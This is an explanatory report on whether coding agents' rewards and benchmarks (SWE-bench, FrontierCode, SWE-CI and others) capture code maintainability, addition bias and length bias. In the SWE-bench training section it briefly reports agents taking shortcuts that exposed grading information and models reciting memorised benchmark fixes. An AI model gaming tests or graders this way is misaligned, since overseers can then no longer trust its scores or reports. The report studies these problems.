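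Some of that gain may come from having more data, since the correctness pairs are only part of the full set. Training on the maintainability pairs alone gave 71 percent on maintainability, well short of 86. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that training on each criterion helps with the others. A larger training set could produce the same pattern, and an experiment with equal numbers of pairs would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

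A reward model's accuracy on maintainability can also depend on its instructions. Themis-RM accepts an instruction that names the criterion to judge. When the instruction listed all five criteria instead of maintainability alone, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maintainability fell from 86 to about 83 percent. A developer who wants a single overall score therefore gets slightly less accurate judgments of maintainability, even from a model that has learned to recognise it.

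The pairs cover only modest upkeep. Of the 1,499 test pairs for readability and maintainability, 1,371 are improvements in coding style taken from commits, and the other 128 are maintainability fixes that an automatic code checker confirmed. All the commits that Paul and colleagues mined changed just one file, so they could not include the better of the two tax repairs, which makes five files read the rate from one table. No one checked whether the preferred version made later changes easier. A high score means that a reward model agrees with what maintainers merged, which is good evidence of maintainability but not a measurement of it.

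Part of Themis-RM's lead may reflect familiarity with this type of pair, because the same procedure produced its training pairs and many of the test pairs. Even so, it beat the best existing model by more than ten points with as few as 8 billion parameters, which makes it hard to argue that maintainability is too subtle for a reward model to learn. The existing models' weakness has more to do with what their training data contained. The manipulation tests by Paul and colleagues covered only correctness, so they don't show whether an agent could learn to fool a reward model that judges maintainability.

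### Why people add when they could remove

Upkeep includes deleting code that nobody needs, and people seem especially prone to overlook deletion. Addition bias is the tendency to improve something by adding to it, even when removing something would work as well or better. If voters, annotators and the writers of training text share this bias, agents could learn it from any of them.

Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021), in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, investigated the bias in eight experiments. The simple tasks described in UVA Magazine's *adding complexity when we should be subtracting it* include editing a document, changing a hole on a mini-golf course and solving a Lego puzzle. People added words to the document more often than they removed them. In the Lego task they tended to add pieces, although removing one piece would have solved it faster.

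People might fail to remove things because they consider removal and reject it, or because it never occurs to them. Adams and colleagues concentrated on the second possibility, according to The Week's *Why people systematically discard subtractive solutions* (2021). In their experiments, people found helpful removals less often when the task did not hint that removal was possible, when they had only one chance to notice that adding worked badly, and when another task took up their attention. A hint would make little difference to someone who had already considered removal and disliked it, so these results favour the view that people overlook it.

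Later experiments mostly support the finding that people favour adding over subtracting. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) mentions a replication of three of the eight experiments, which confirmed the bias. A second replication found it to a lesser extent. The commentary *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021) questioned whether the bias always applies. For example, when people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they more often undo something they did than add something they failed to do.

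When people use coding agents, overlooking removal should affect what they request more than how they judge what they get. A voter who does not think of removing something will not ask for it, which fits the requests for extra features on BigCodeArena. But a voter comparing two finished programs doesn't need to think of removal. If an agent has already removed a useless menu from one of them, the voter may well see that this version is better.

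### Tests of language models in 2024

In 2024, two groups gave language models similar tasks, none of which involved code. Developers have since replaced all of these models with far more capable ones, so the results don't describe current agents.

Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Solution Efficiency and Valence of Instruction on Additive and Subtractive Solution Strategies*, compared 588 people with 680 answers from GPT-4 in four experiments. In two, the task was to make a grid symmetrical by filling or emptying squares. In the other two, it was to edit a 76-word summary of a newspaper article so that its length fell outside a forbidden range. GPT-4 added in 71 percent of its answers and people in 57 percent of theirs.

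People took effort into account, but GPT-4 did not. When cutting the summary and extending it took equal effort, 57 percent of people made it longer. That fell to 39 percent when Uhler and colleagues shifted the forbidden range so that cutting took far fewer words than extending, while GPT-4's rate rose from 78 to 91 percent. GPT-4 also lengthened 96 percent of summaries when the instruction was to "improve" them, compared with 76 percent when it was to "edit" them. The change in wording made no significant difference to people.

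However, GPT-4's answers were mostly wrong, so it is doubtful that they show a strategy. It solved the grid correctly in 8 of 340 attempts. In the condition where it lengthened 91 percent of the summaries, only 15 percent of its answers fell outside the forbidden range, and the rest were typically a little longer than the original. GPT-4 may just have written slightly more than it was given, without planning to solve the problem by adding.

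Santagata and De Nobili tested several models on a wider range of tasks and got less uniform results. In one task, they asked how to make a tower of five Lego bricks and a tower of four the same height with the fewest pieces. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested adding a brick in all 1,000 trials, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 76 percent of its valid answers. Llama 3.1 70B suggested removing one in 98 percent. Both solutions are equally good, so preferring either is a habit rather than an error.

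Santagata and De Nobili's summarising task is closer to upkeep, because the models had to revise existing work. Each model summarised a text about the Roman Empire and was then asked to improve its summary. GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened its own summary in 98 percent of trials, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 59 percent. Mistral 7B lengthened its own summary in 59 percent of trials. When told the summary was somebody else's work, Mistral lengthened it in 75 percent of trials and GPT-3.5 did so in 38 percent, up from under 2 percent for its own summary.

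In another task, the models had to suggest improvements to a soup recipe. When the recipe had five ingredients, nearly every suggestion was to add something. When it had 50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always suggested removing something, but it also proposed an addition in 87 percent of its answers. This is similar to a code clean-up that also introduces something new.

The models did not add in every situation. Their behavior depended on the task, the wording and probably the starting point, since a 76-word summary leaves less to cut than a recipe with 50 ingredients. These experiments make addition bias in agents plausible, but only tests on real code can show whether agents have it.

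### Rewards for length

Preference training could also encourage addition more simply, by favoring longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained language models on preference-based rewards in three settings, including question answering, and found that much of the increase in reward came from longer answers. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary preference training. The researchers traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which had learned to associate length with approval from the preference data. Human judges of literature may also favor length. Uhler and colleagues cite an analysis in which the longer novels on award shortlists were more likely to win.

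A hypothetical example shows how a slight preference can grow during training. Suppose voters choose the program with 100 extra lines 55 percent of the time, perhaps because the extra lines often add a feature. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a lead of 0.2 points. If the reward model increases the lead in proportion to the extra lines, 500 of them add a full point, which implies that 73 percent of voters would prefer the longer program. The agent can then raise its reward by writing a program that long, even if no voter saw one.

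A reward for length would have mixed effects on upkeep. An agent might write more tests and documentation, since both make a project longer. It might also copy a block of code five times instead of writing one shared function, and it would have a reason not to delete anything. But whether deleting code shortens the answer depends on the answer's format. On BigCodeArena, a model returns the whole program, so removing a feature makes the answer shorter. An agent that returns a patch has to list the deleted lines, so a large clean-up can look long.

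The evidence on length comes from prose, and a reward model for code may behave differently. Researchers could check by comparing its scores for pairs of programs that do the same thing, one of them padded with useless code.

### Did the habit come from votes or from ordinary text?

If current agents do prefer adding to removing, the habit may come from their pretraining text rather than from preference votes. Santagata and De Nobili cite a 2023 study by Winter and colleagues, which found that words such as "add" and "more" are more common in American English than "subtract" and "less". According to Uhler and colleagues, the study also found that words for adding appear in more positive contexts, and that verbs of improvement go with addition more often than neutral verbs of change do. In the same study, GPT-3 predicted "adding" more often than "removing" after verbs of change, and the difference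 was larger after verbs of improvement.

This fits the rival explanation well. That explanation would account for GPT-4 lengthening more summaries when asked to "improve" them, even if no voter had rewarded length. Models might also learn this habit from public code, since most projects grow as they age. But GPT-3 is not a perfectly clean case, because OpenAI trained later versions on human feedback and released them under the same name.

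Some of the 2024 results are hard to explain by training text alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B both learned from enormous amounts of human writing, yet one nearly always cut its own summaries and the other usually extended them. Later training is one possible reason. If so, it can lead a model to cut as well as to add.

Testing one model before and after preference training could separate the two explanations. Researchers would prepare pairs of correct patches for the same task, one that mainly adds code and one that mainly removes it. A model may not follow instructions reliably before preference training, but researchers can calculate which patch it gives the higher probability. The text of the two patches should be about equally long, because longer texts generally get lower probabilities.

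The researchers would then train three copies of the model. The first would learn from ordinary votes. The second would learn from the same pairs of answers with the votes shuffled at random, to measure how much the training process itself changes the model's preference. The third would learn from maintainers' choices like those Paul and colleagues collected. Suppose the original model favours the adding patch in 60 percent of pairs, the copy with shuffled votes in 61 percent and the copy with real votes in 72 percent. Ordinary text would then explain most of the original model's ten-point lean above an even split, and the real votes would add about eleven points. If the copy with real votes stayed near 60 percent, the votes would not be the cause of the bias. If the copy trained on maintainers' choices fell to 50 percent, preference training could correct the bias whatever its source.

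The copies should also write their own patches, because choosing between two finished patches doesn't test whether a model thinks of removing code. In the experiments by Adams and colleagues, that is the step where people go wrong. A model might always recognise when a deletion is the better patch and still never propose one itself.

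## Scoring one change at a time: SWE-bench and its successors

Tests, rather than votes, are the main signal for agents that work on existing projects. Masud and colleagues found that researchers who train agents to resolve reported issues mostly reward them for passing tests. The best-known collection of such tasks is SWE-bench, which dates from 2023. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) calls it one of the benchmarks that AI labs "love to list" in their model releases.

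### One patch, two groups of tests

The full SWE-bench has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. More than a third come from Django, a framework for building websites. Each problem began as a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) that somebody later resolved.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring rule. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. It submits a patch and succeeds only if the patched code passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test.

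In one of the Django tasks, two validators checked usernames, one for names in plain English letters and one for names in any alphabet. Each had its own copy of the pattern for permitted names. The pattern ended in a dollar sign, which in Python also matches just before a final line break, so both validators accepted names with an invisible line break at the end. After somebody reported this, the human fix replaced the dollar sign in both copies with a marker that matches only the very end of the name.

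An agent succeeds at this task if its patch makes the validators reject such names and breaks nothing that the old tests check. That is a real benefit to people who run Django sites. But several quite different patches could get the same mark:

- A patch that stores the pattern once for both validators, so that the next correction takes one edit instead of two.
- A patch that repeats the human fix and adds 60 lines of code that never run.
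- A patch that also changes how the validators treat some unusual name that no test tries.
- A patch that leaves the same mistake in another pattern elsewhere in the project, because nobody had reported it there.

The human fix itself left the pattern in two places. That was probably sensible for two short lines in the same file, and a rule that always required the tidier version would be wrong here. But the SWE-bench rule also wouldn't penalize five copies in five files, like those in the tax example.

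### Does SWE-bench already score upkeep?

SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, largely rewards upkeep, which counts against the claim that training and test signals ignore it. Many of its tasks are real repairs that maintainers wanted and merged, and the pass-to-pass tests reward an agent for preserving what works. Some tasks also reward removing code. In one from Astropy, a library for astronomers, the human fix deletes seven lines that automatically converted certain data, and adds none.

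However, every task starts from an issue that someone noticed and wrote down. SWE-bench therefore tests corrective upkeep, along with some feature requests. For example, one task is to make the diagrams produced by pylint, a Python code checker, show more information. Preventive upkeep has no issue to start from. The pass-to-pass tests limit the damage an agent may do, but they give no credit for leaving the code in better shape.

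Masud and colleagues draw a similar boundary. Their survey's "code maintenance" group contains only issue resolution, program repair and bug localisation (finding the faulty code). The coverage claim, that the signals contain few upkeep tasks, is therefore wrong about repairs but looks right about preventive work.

### The same rule as a training reward

Developers can use the SWE-bench rule almost unchanged as an all-or-nothing training reward. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains agents on such a reward inside existing harnesses, the programs that supply a model with tools and instructions.

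Du and colleagues trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model in three harnesses. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller and cleaner version of SWE-bench, rose from 64.0 to 70.4 percent in the first, 62.4 to 68.2 percent in the second and 57.2 to 66.6 percent in the third. These scores don't measure whether its patches became easier or harder to maintain.

Training on this reward can also reinforce unintended ways of passing the tests. Du and colleagues saw agents take shortcuts that exposed grading information, so they hid each project's history during the attempt and restricted network access. These defences guard against cheating, but they don't address badly written patches that pass without cheating.

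The training algorithm may add a bias of its own. Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of the group comparison in the earlier example of eight attempts. It gives an attempt with reward r the value

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of the eight attempts pass, each passing attempt gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The original form of GRPO then divides each attempt's contribution by its length in tokens, the word fragments a model writes in. It therefore penalizes each token of a 1,000-token failure five times as heavily as each token of a 5,000-token failure.

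Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on the quality of AI-written code, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that GRPO "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)". The connection between this bias and bloated code is weak. GRPO divides each response's training signal by its length, which also gives short successes more reinforcement per token than long ones, so among patches that pass, it favours brevity. An agent's response also includes its reasoning and commands, and the patch may be a small part of it. Kadam knows of no study that directly measures whether long reasoning leads to long code.

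### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 of the original problems and keeping 500. Developers soon made it a standard part of model launches. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

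OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks, mostly in the tests. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, a solution could pass only if it matched details of the human solution that were not specified in the issue. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that was not described in the issue.

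The overly strict tests matter for upkeep because they can penalise a better-organised solution. The tests for the pylint task import a function, `get_annotation`, that the human programmer happened to create. An agent that adds less code by solving the problem inside an existing function fails these tests.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash recited the Django username issue and its fix when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced other fixes after some prompting.

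Scores nevertheless kept rising. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5 in June, and Kadam reports 97 percent for the leading system on September 1. A system that passes 97 percent of the 500 tasks fails only 15, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 tasks (the audit's 59.4 percent) that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some of them, but familiarity with the answers probably explains part of the result. With scores this high, the benchmark can hardly distinguish good agents from each other, let alone good patches.

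OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its tasks are longer, but an agent still has to pass new tests for a feature without breaking existing functions, so the scoring misses the same things. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while in 9.4 percent of the tasks, human reviewers judged that the tests covered so little that incomplete work could pass.

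### Would a maintainer merge it?

Maintainers can see much of what the tests miss, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four of them to review patches as they would in real life. The four maintainers came from three SWE-bench projects: scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). METR reported the results in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

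The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and they weren't told which patches people had written. They accepted 68 percent of the human patches, which shows how much such verdicts vary. To correct for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68 percent, so a raw rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent.

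Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

This supports the measurement claim, that the signals do not detect good or bad upkeep, but not all the refusals were about upkeep. Maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the last is clearly about maintainability, and the first is an ordinary failure that better tests might have caught.

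The reasons for rejecting patches also changed from model to model, mostly in ways that a test score alone would not show. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the merge rate barely improved, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly by writing better code. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

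METR made the review easier for the agents by deleting leftover debugging files from their patches and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. But each agent had only one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, so the study is weak evidence about what agents can do. The models are also more than a year old. METR found some evidence that merge rates were improving more slowly than test scores, but that evidence largely disappeared when it counted only models that were the best available at their release.

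Studies disagree on whether models with higher test scores write more maintainable code. Kadam tested thirteen current models and found that the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. An earlier study by Sonar, which makes code-checking software, found "no direct correlation" between a model's pass rate and the number of problems in its passing solutions. Kadam's result is the better guide to current models because it covers newer ones. If it holds, developers who choose the model with the highest test score will often get more maintainable code. But a correlation across models doesn't help during training, where the algorithm compares attempts by the same model and gives every passing patch the same reward.

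### FrontierCode: a benchmark with a reviewer's checklist

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' judgment into a benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June 2026. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task.

Every task has a checklist. Some items are blockers, faults for which the maintainer would refuse the patch, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The other items cover lesser matters such as style and readability, and they lower the score of a patch that passes. The checks include several that SWE-bench lacks:

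- The scoring program runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail. A test that passes there doesn't detect the problem.
- A scope check limits which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add.
- A language model reads the patch and judges whether it follows the project's conventions and sound design.

In one refactoring task from the C++ project jsonschema, for example, the agent has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The result looks the same for now, but if somebody later changes the function to write warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch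 scores zero.

This benchmark gives different scores to two patches that behave identically today and differ only in how safely someone can change them later, so the measurement claim is not true of every benchmark.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is harder than version 1.1. It draws on 55 percent more projects, adds security and performance work, and has human-approved solutions that change 67 percent more files. It also begins to reward upkeep that nobody asked for, because it puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent could infer from the code even though the request doesn't state them. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

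| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Models that scored close together on the older version score far apart on the new one. Stricter standards may explain part of this, but the tasks are also larger, and the total scores don't separate the two causes. The poor result of Cognition's own model, SWE-2, suggests that the company did not design the benchmark to favour itself.

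In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 percent, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. At its highest effort setting, the model cost more, an average of $44.70 per task, but scored lower than at the next setting down. The share of patches a maintainer would merge must be at least as high as the score, because a patch can clear every blocker and still lose points for small faults.

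The scope check discourages some preventive upkeep. Lu and colleagues want a good patch to avoid "unnecessary refactors", so an agent that tidies a neighbouring module unasked may lose points or fail. This rule is reasonable because maintainers must review every extra line, but it means FrontierCode mostly rewards doing the requested change well, and rewards refactoring only when the request calls for it. The checklist also records what a maintainer expects to cause trouble later, but testing that expectation requires many successive changes.

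### What developers report at a launch

Launch announcements show which skills developers want buyers to compare. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) reported results on FrontierCode 1.1, DeepSWE and two versions of Terminal-Bench. The June table in R&D World still included SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In November, Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with its rivals on FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2, among other tests.

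None of these benchmarks is devoted to refactoring, migration (moving software to a new language, platform or version) or updating dependencies. FrontierCode includes some of this work, as the warning function shows, but has no separate score for it. FrontierSWE leans towards new work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, its 34 tasks include training a weather-forecasting model and writing a new version of git, the standard program for tracking code changes, in the language Zig. It also has performance tasks, which can count as upkeep when an agent speeds up an existing program.

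The announcements do mention migration, but as an anecdote. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens its list of achievements with "otherwise-infeasible software migrations" that the models helped its engineers complete. Developers evidently think buyers care about such work, even though they don't score it separately.

Migration would not be especially hard to score. Masud and colleagues describe training systems for translating programs between languages, which reward translations that compile and behave like the original. Fail-to-pass tests also suit migration well, because the old code does not yet run on the new platform. Refactoring needs an additional check, because the tests already pass before the agent begins. One solution, used in the jsonschema task, is to run ordinary tests to check that the program still works and separately check the code's structure to determine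 whether the agent refactored it properly.

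## SWE-CI: following a codebase through months of changes

SWE-CI is a benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in March 2026. FrontierCode relies on maintainers' predictions, but SWE-CI has the agent make the later changes itself. The agent works on the same project for many rounds, so a clumsy decision in an early round can make its later work harder. The "CI" stands for continuous integration, the practice of merging small changes often and running automatic tests after each one.

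### Two agents and a later version of the project

In each task, the agent starts from an earlier version of a real Python project and tries to make it pass the tests of a later version. There are 100 tasks from 68 projects. The human developers took an average of 233 days and 71 commits to get from the earlier version to the later one, and in every task they changed at least 500 lines of code, not counting tests. Chen and colleagues had 137 candidates after filtering and kept the 100 with the longest histories.

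Two agents, an architect and a programmer, share the work, and by default both run on the same model. The architect studies the failing tests, looks for the causes in the code and writes a short requirements document. It may list up to five of the most urgent requirements, and must describe how the program should behave without prescribing how to write it. The programmer then changes the code to meet those requirements. The tests run again and the cycle repeats, for up to 20 rounds.

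Suppose the online shop from the tax example were one of these projects. In round 3, the programmer has to add a Norwegian tax rate and types the number into five files. The tests pass, and one-shot scoring would end the task there. In round 9, a new requirement makes the rate depend on the type of product, so the programmer has to change it in five places and could miss one.

### How EvoScore works

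The basic measure is the normalised change, a(c), which records how far a version of the code, c, has moved from the starting version towards the developers' later version. Let n(c) be the number of tests that c passes, c0 the starting version and c* the developers' later version. Then

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c0)) / (n(c*) − n(c0)) if c passes at least as many tests as c0

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c0)) / n(c0) if it passes fewer

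a(c) is 0 for the starting version, 1 for code that passes every test the later version passes, and −1 for code that passes none. If the starting version passes 200 tests and the later one passes 250, an agent whose code passes 230 scores 0.6, and one whose code passes 170 scores −0.15.

EvoScore is a weighted average of these values over all N rounds:

EvoScore = (g·a(c1) + g²·a(c2) + … + g^N·a(cN)) / (g + g² + … + g^N)

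Chen and colleagues write g as the Greek letter gamma. When g is 1, every round counts equally. Later rounds count more when g is above 1, and earlier rounds count more when it is below 1. The table shows two invented agents over three rounds.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, g = 0.5 | EvoScore, g = 1 | EvoScore, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
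| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Agent A starts fast and then breaks things, while Agent B improves steadily. They tie when all rounds count equally, and B wins when later rounds count more. The choice of g matters a great deal in a long run. With 20 rounds and g = 2, the last round has about half the total weight.

EvoScore is based on the idea that code which is hard to change will lead to slow progress or broken tests later. That makes it a more direct measure of maintainability than a reviewer's opinion, and it could in principle serve as a training reward. But it is still an inference from test results, so B may have written better code than A, or may just have been slow to understand the project.

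The score also subtracts losses from gains. With the numbers above, an agent that makes 40 new tests pass and breaks 10 old ones scores 0.6 for the round, the same as an agent that makes 30 pass and breaks none. It therefore helps that Chen and colleagues report regressions separately.

### What happened to twenty models

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers. They used a strict measure of regressions, the share of tasks in which the agent never broke a passing test in any round. This share was below 25 percent for most models. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, exceeded 50 percent.

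These figures look worse than they are, because an agent has many chances to break something. An agent with a 7 percent chance of causing a regression in each round will get through 20 rounds without one only 23 percent of the time. An agent also fails this measure if it breaks a test in round 4 and repairs it in round 5, even though the project ends up undamaged. There is also no figure for how often the human developers broke their own tests over the same 71 commits.

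The Claude models' lead is real but may partly reflect speed. Stronger models tended to finish their tasks early, while weaker ones used all 20 rounds. At the same 7 percent risk per round, an agent that finishes in 10 rounds has a clean record 48 percent of the time, about twice as often as an equally careful agent that uses all 20.

Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models. This is weak evidence that the code got harder to work on, since 20 coin tosses give 12 or more heads a quarter of the time. For 11 models, each regression also affected fewer tests in later rounds. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agents dealt with the easy requirements first and then resorted to trial and error on the hard ones. That would make regressions more frequent even in well-organised code.

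The clearest result is that every developer's newer models scored higher than its older ones, with the models released in 2026 improving the most. Most models still completed fewer than half of the tasks, but whatever the developers were rewarding in that period did not stop their models from getting better at long-running work. This counts against the strongest version of the causal claim, that training for quick results makes agents steadily worse at maintaining code.

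### Tidy on the surface

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' code with the developers' own on the tasks the agents completed, using two automatic measures. The first was the score from pylint, which checks conventions such as line length and variable naming. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than the developers on pylint more often than not. The second was the maintainability index, a formula that rates code partly by its cyclomatic complexity, the number of separate paths through it. Code with many nested conditions rates badly. All 20 models scored worse than the developers on the index more often than they scored better.

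All 20 models also generally changed fewer lines than the developers had, so the problems with their code did not include the padding that a reward for length would produce. Chen and colleagues think the developers used the extra lines to improve the code's structure for the future, while the agents made the smallest change that would satisfy the current requirement.

This is some of the best support in SWE-CI for the behaviour claim, that agents do too little upkeep unless told to. But the developers' changes are also longer because they include everything the developers did in those months, including features and documentation that no test covers. The agents had no way of knowing about that work and no reason to do it. Some of the missing lines are probably skipped upkeep, and some are this other work. The difference in the maintainability index is harder to explain away, although the index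 is only a formula, and a low rating does not prove that anyone had trouble changing the code later.

More recent models also have room to improve. Ehrenberg (2026) reports results from Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the data company Snorkel in which a panel of language models helps judge solutions. In July, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for the highest rate of solutions that counted as "tasteful", at 34.7 percent. That figure alone doesn't show how many of the other solutions worked but were badly written, or how much extra work those would cause later.

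### Do the rankings reveal how developers train their models?

Changing g produced the finding closest to the causal claim. As later rounds counted for more, models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT series fell in the ranking, while the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Claude and Doubao models roughly kept their places, because their scores were far enough above or below the others that the weighting made little difference. Models from the same developer mostly moved in the same direction, so Chen and colleagues conjecture that the shifts come from how each company trains its models.

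The guess is reasonable, since we would expect a pattern like this if one company rewarded quick test passes and another rewarded results over many steps. But Chen and colleagues did not know what rewards the companies had used, and models from one company have much else in common, such as pretraining data and general design, that could also make them behave alike.

A model can also fall in the ranking as g rises without having written bad code. A third agent, C, might quickly do the easy part and then get stuck, scoring 0.6 in every round. Its EvoScore would be 0.60 whatever the value of g. Agent B from the table scores 0.50 when g = 1 and 0.62 when g = 3, so C would drop from first place to second. C may have got stuck because the remaining requirements were too hard for it, not because it favored short-term gains. In SWE-CI, models from every developer made their fastest progress in the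 first four rounds, so many of them may have resembled C to some degree. Rankings also exaggerate such effects, because when several models have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can move one of them several places.

The harness may also have contributed to the GPT models' fall in the SWE-CI ranking. By default, SWE-CI ran every model in iFlow CLI, which may suit some models better than others. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows how much the harness can affect scores. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7 percent in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, and 50.5 percent in a plainer one. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 52.1 and 37.4 percent, respectively. But a poorly suited harness would explain the fall only if it hurt the GPT models more in late rounds than in early ones, which is possible but speculative.

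Comparing two models from the same company removes some of these differences. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which also has agents develop a project continuously, tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, a version that OpenAI tuned for coding. The results suggested that tuning a model for isolated coding tasks does not necessarily help it with long-running development. This comparison is closer to the experiment needed to test the causal claim, which would train two copies of one model with different rewards, but people outside OpenAI don't know everything that differs between these two models. The next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, did substantially better, so models tuned for code can still improve at long tasks.

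For now, the shifting rankings are a good reason to run that experiment. They don't tell us how it would come out.

### The upkeep that SWE-CI leaves out

SWE-CI tests maintenance in the broad sense, which includes adding features. An agent makes progress only by passing tests that the starting version fails, and many of those tests presumably exist because the developers added features. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether an agent can keep extending a project without damaging it. That depends on how maintainable the code is, but it doesn't show whether the agent does upkeep.

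SWE-CI leaves out some routine upkeep. Chen and colleagues chose stretches of history in which the project's dependencies never changed, so that both versions could run in the same prepared environment. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but it excludes updating an outside package, one of the most common chores in a real project. The agents are also not allowed to edit the tests, so they get no credit for repairing an unreliable test or adding a missing one. Deleting unused code earns credit only through its effect on later rounds.

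In an online discussion of the benchmark started by mpweiher, a commenter proposed labeling the original commits as features, refactoring, bug fixes or interface changes, and reporting a score for each type. This would show how much of SWE-CI is upkeep in the narrower sense, and whether models that do well on features also do well on the other types.

Other benchmarks cover some of the missing work. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) is about keeping tests and code consistent as both change. In *SWE Refactor Bench*, Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) give agents 20 whole-project migrations. They point out that when a benchmark checks only behaviour, an agent can pass every test without migrating anything, by copying the old implementation into the new project. So they check that the migration took place before they check whether the program works.

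### Longer chains and newer models

The SWE-CI results are from March 2026 and cover models that are now several generations old. Agents still struggle with long sequences of changes in more recent tests of the same general ability, although *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at about 96 percent on the one-shot SWE-bench Verified.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), from November, has 69 tasks in nine programming languages. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests to build, extend, upgrade or optimise a program, and the agent starts each request from the code it produced for the previous ones. The best of nine models solved 18.5 percent of the chains. Thirty-eight of the chains were not solved by any model.

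Larger tasks and compounding errors contribute to the drop from 96 to 18.5 percent, so the drop does not measure how badly agents maintain their own code. Each step is a job of several hours, much larger than a typical SWE-bench issue. If a model had an 85 percent chance of completing each step, and a chain counted as solved only when every step succeeded, it would solve just 20 percent of ten-step chains, even if its earlier code never made later steps harder.

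*SWE-Milestone* made a better comparison by giving agents the same milestones to do separately and continuously. The largest difference was on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2 percent separately and 21.1 percent continuously. It could evidently do the milestones themselves, so the trouble came from what it carried forward from earlier ones.

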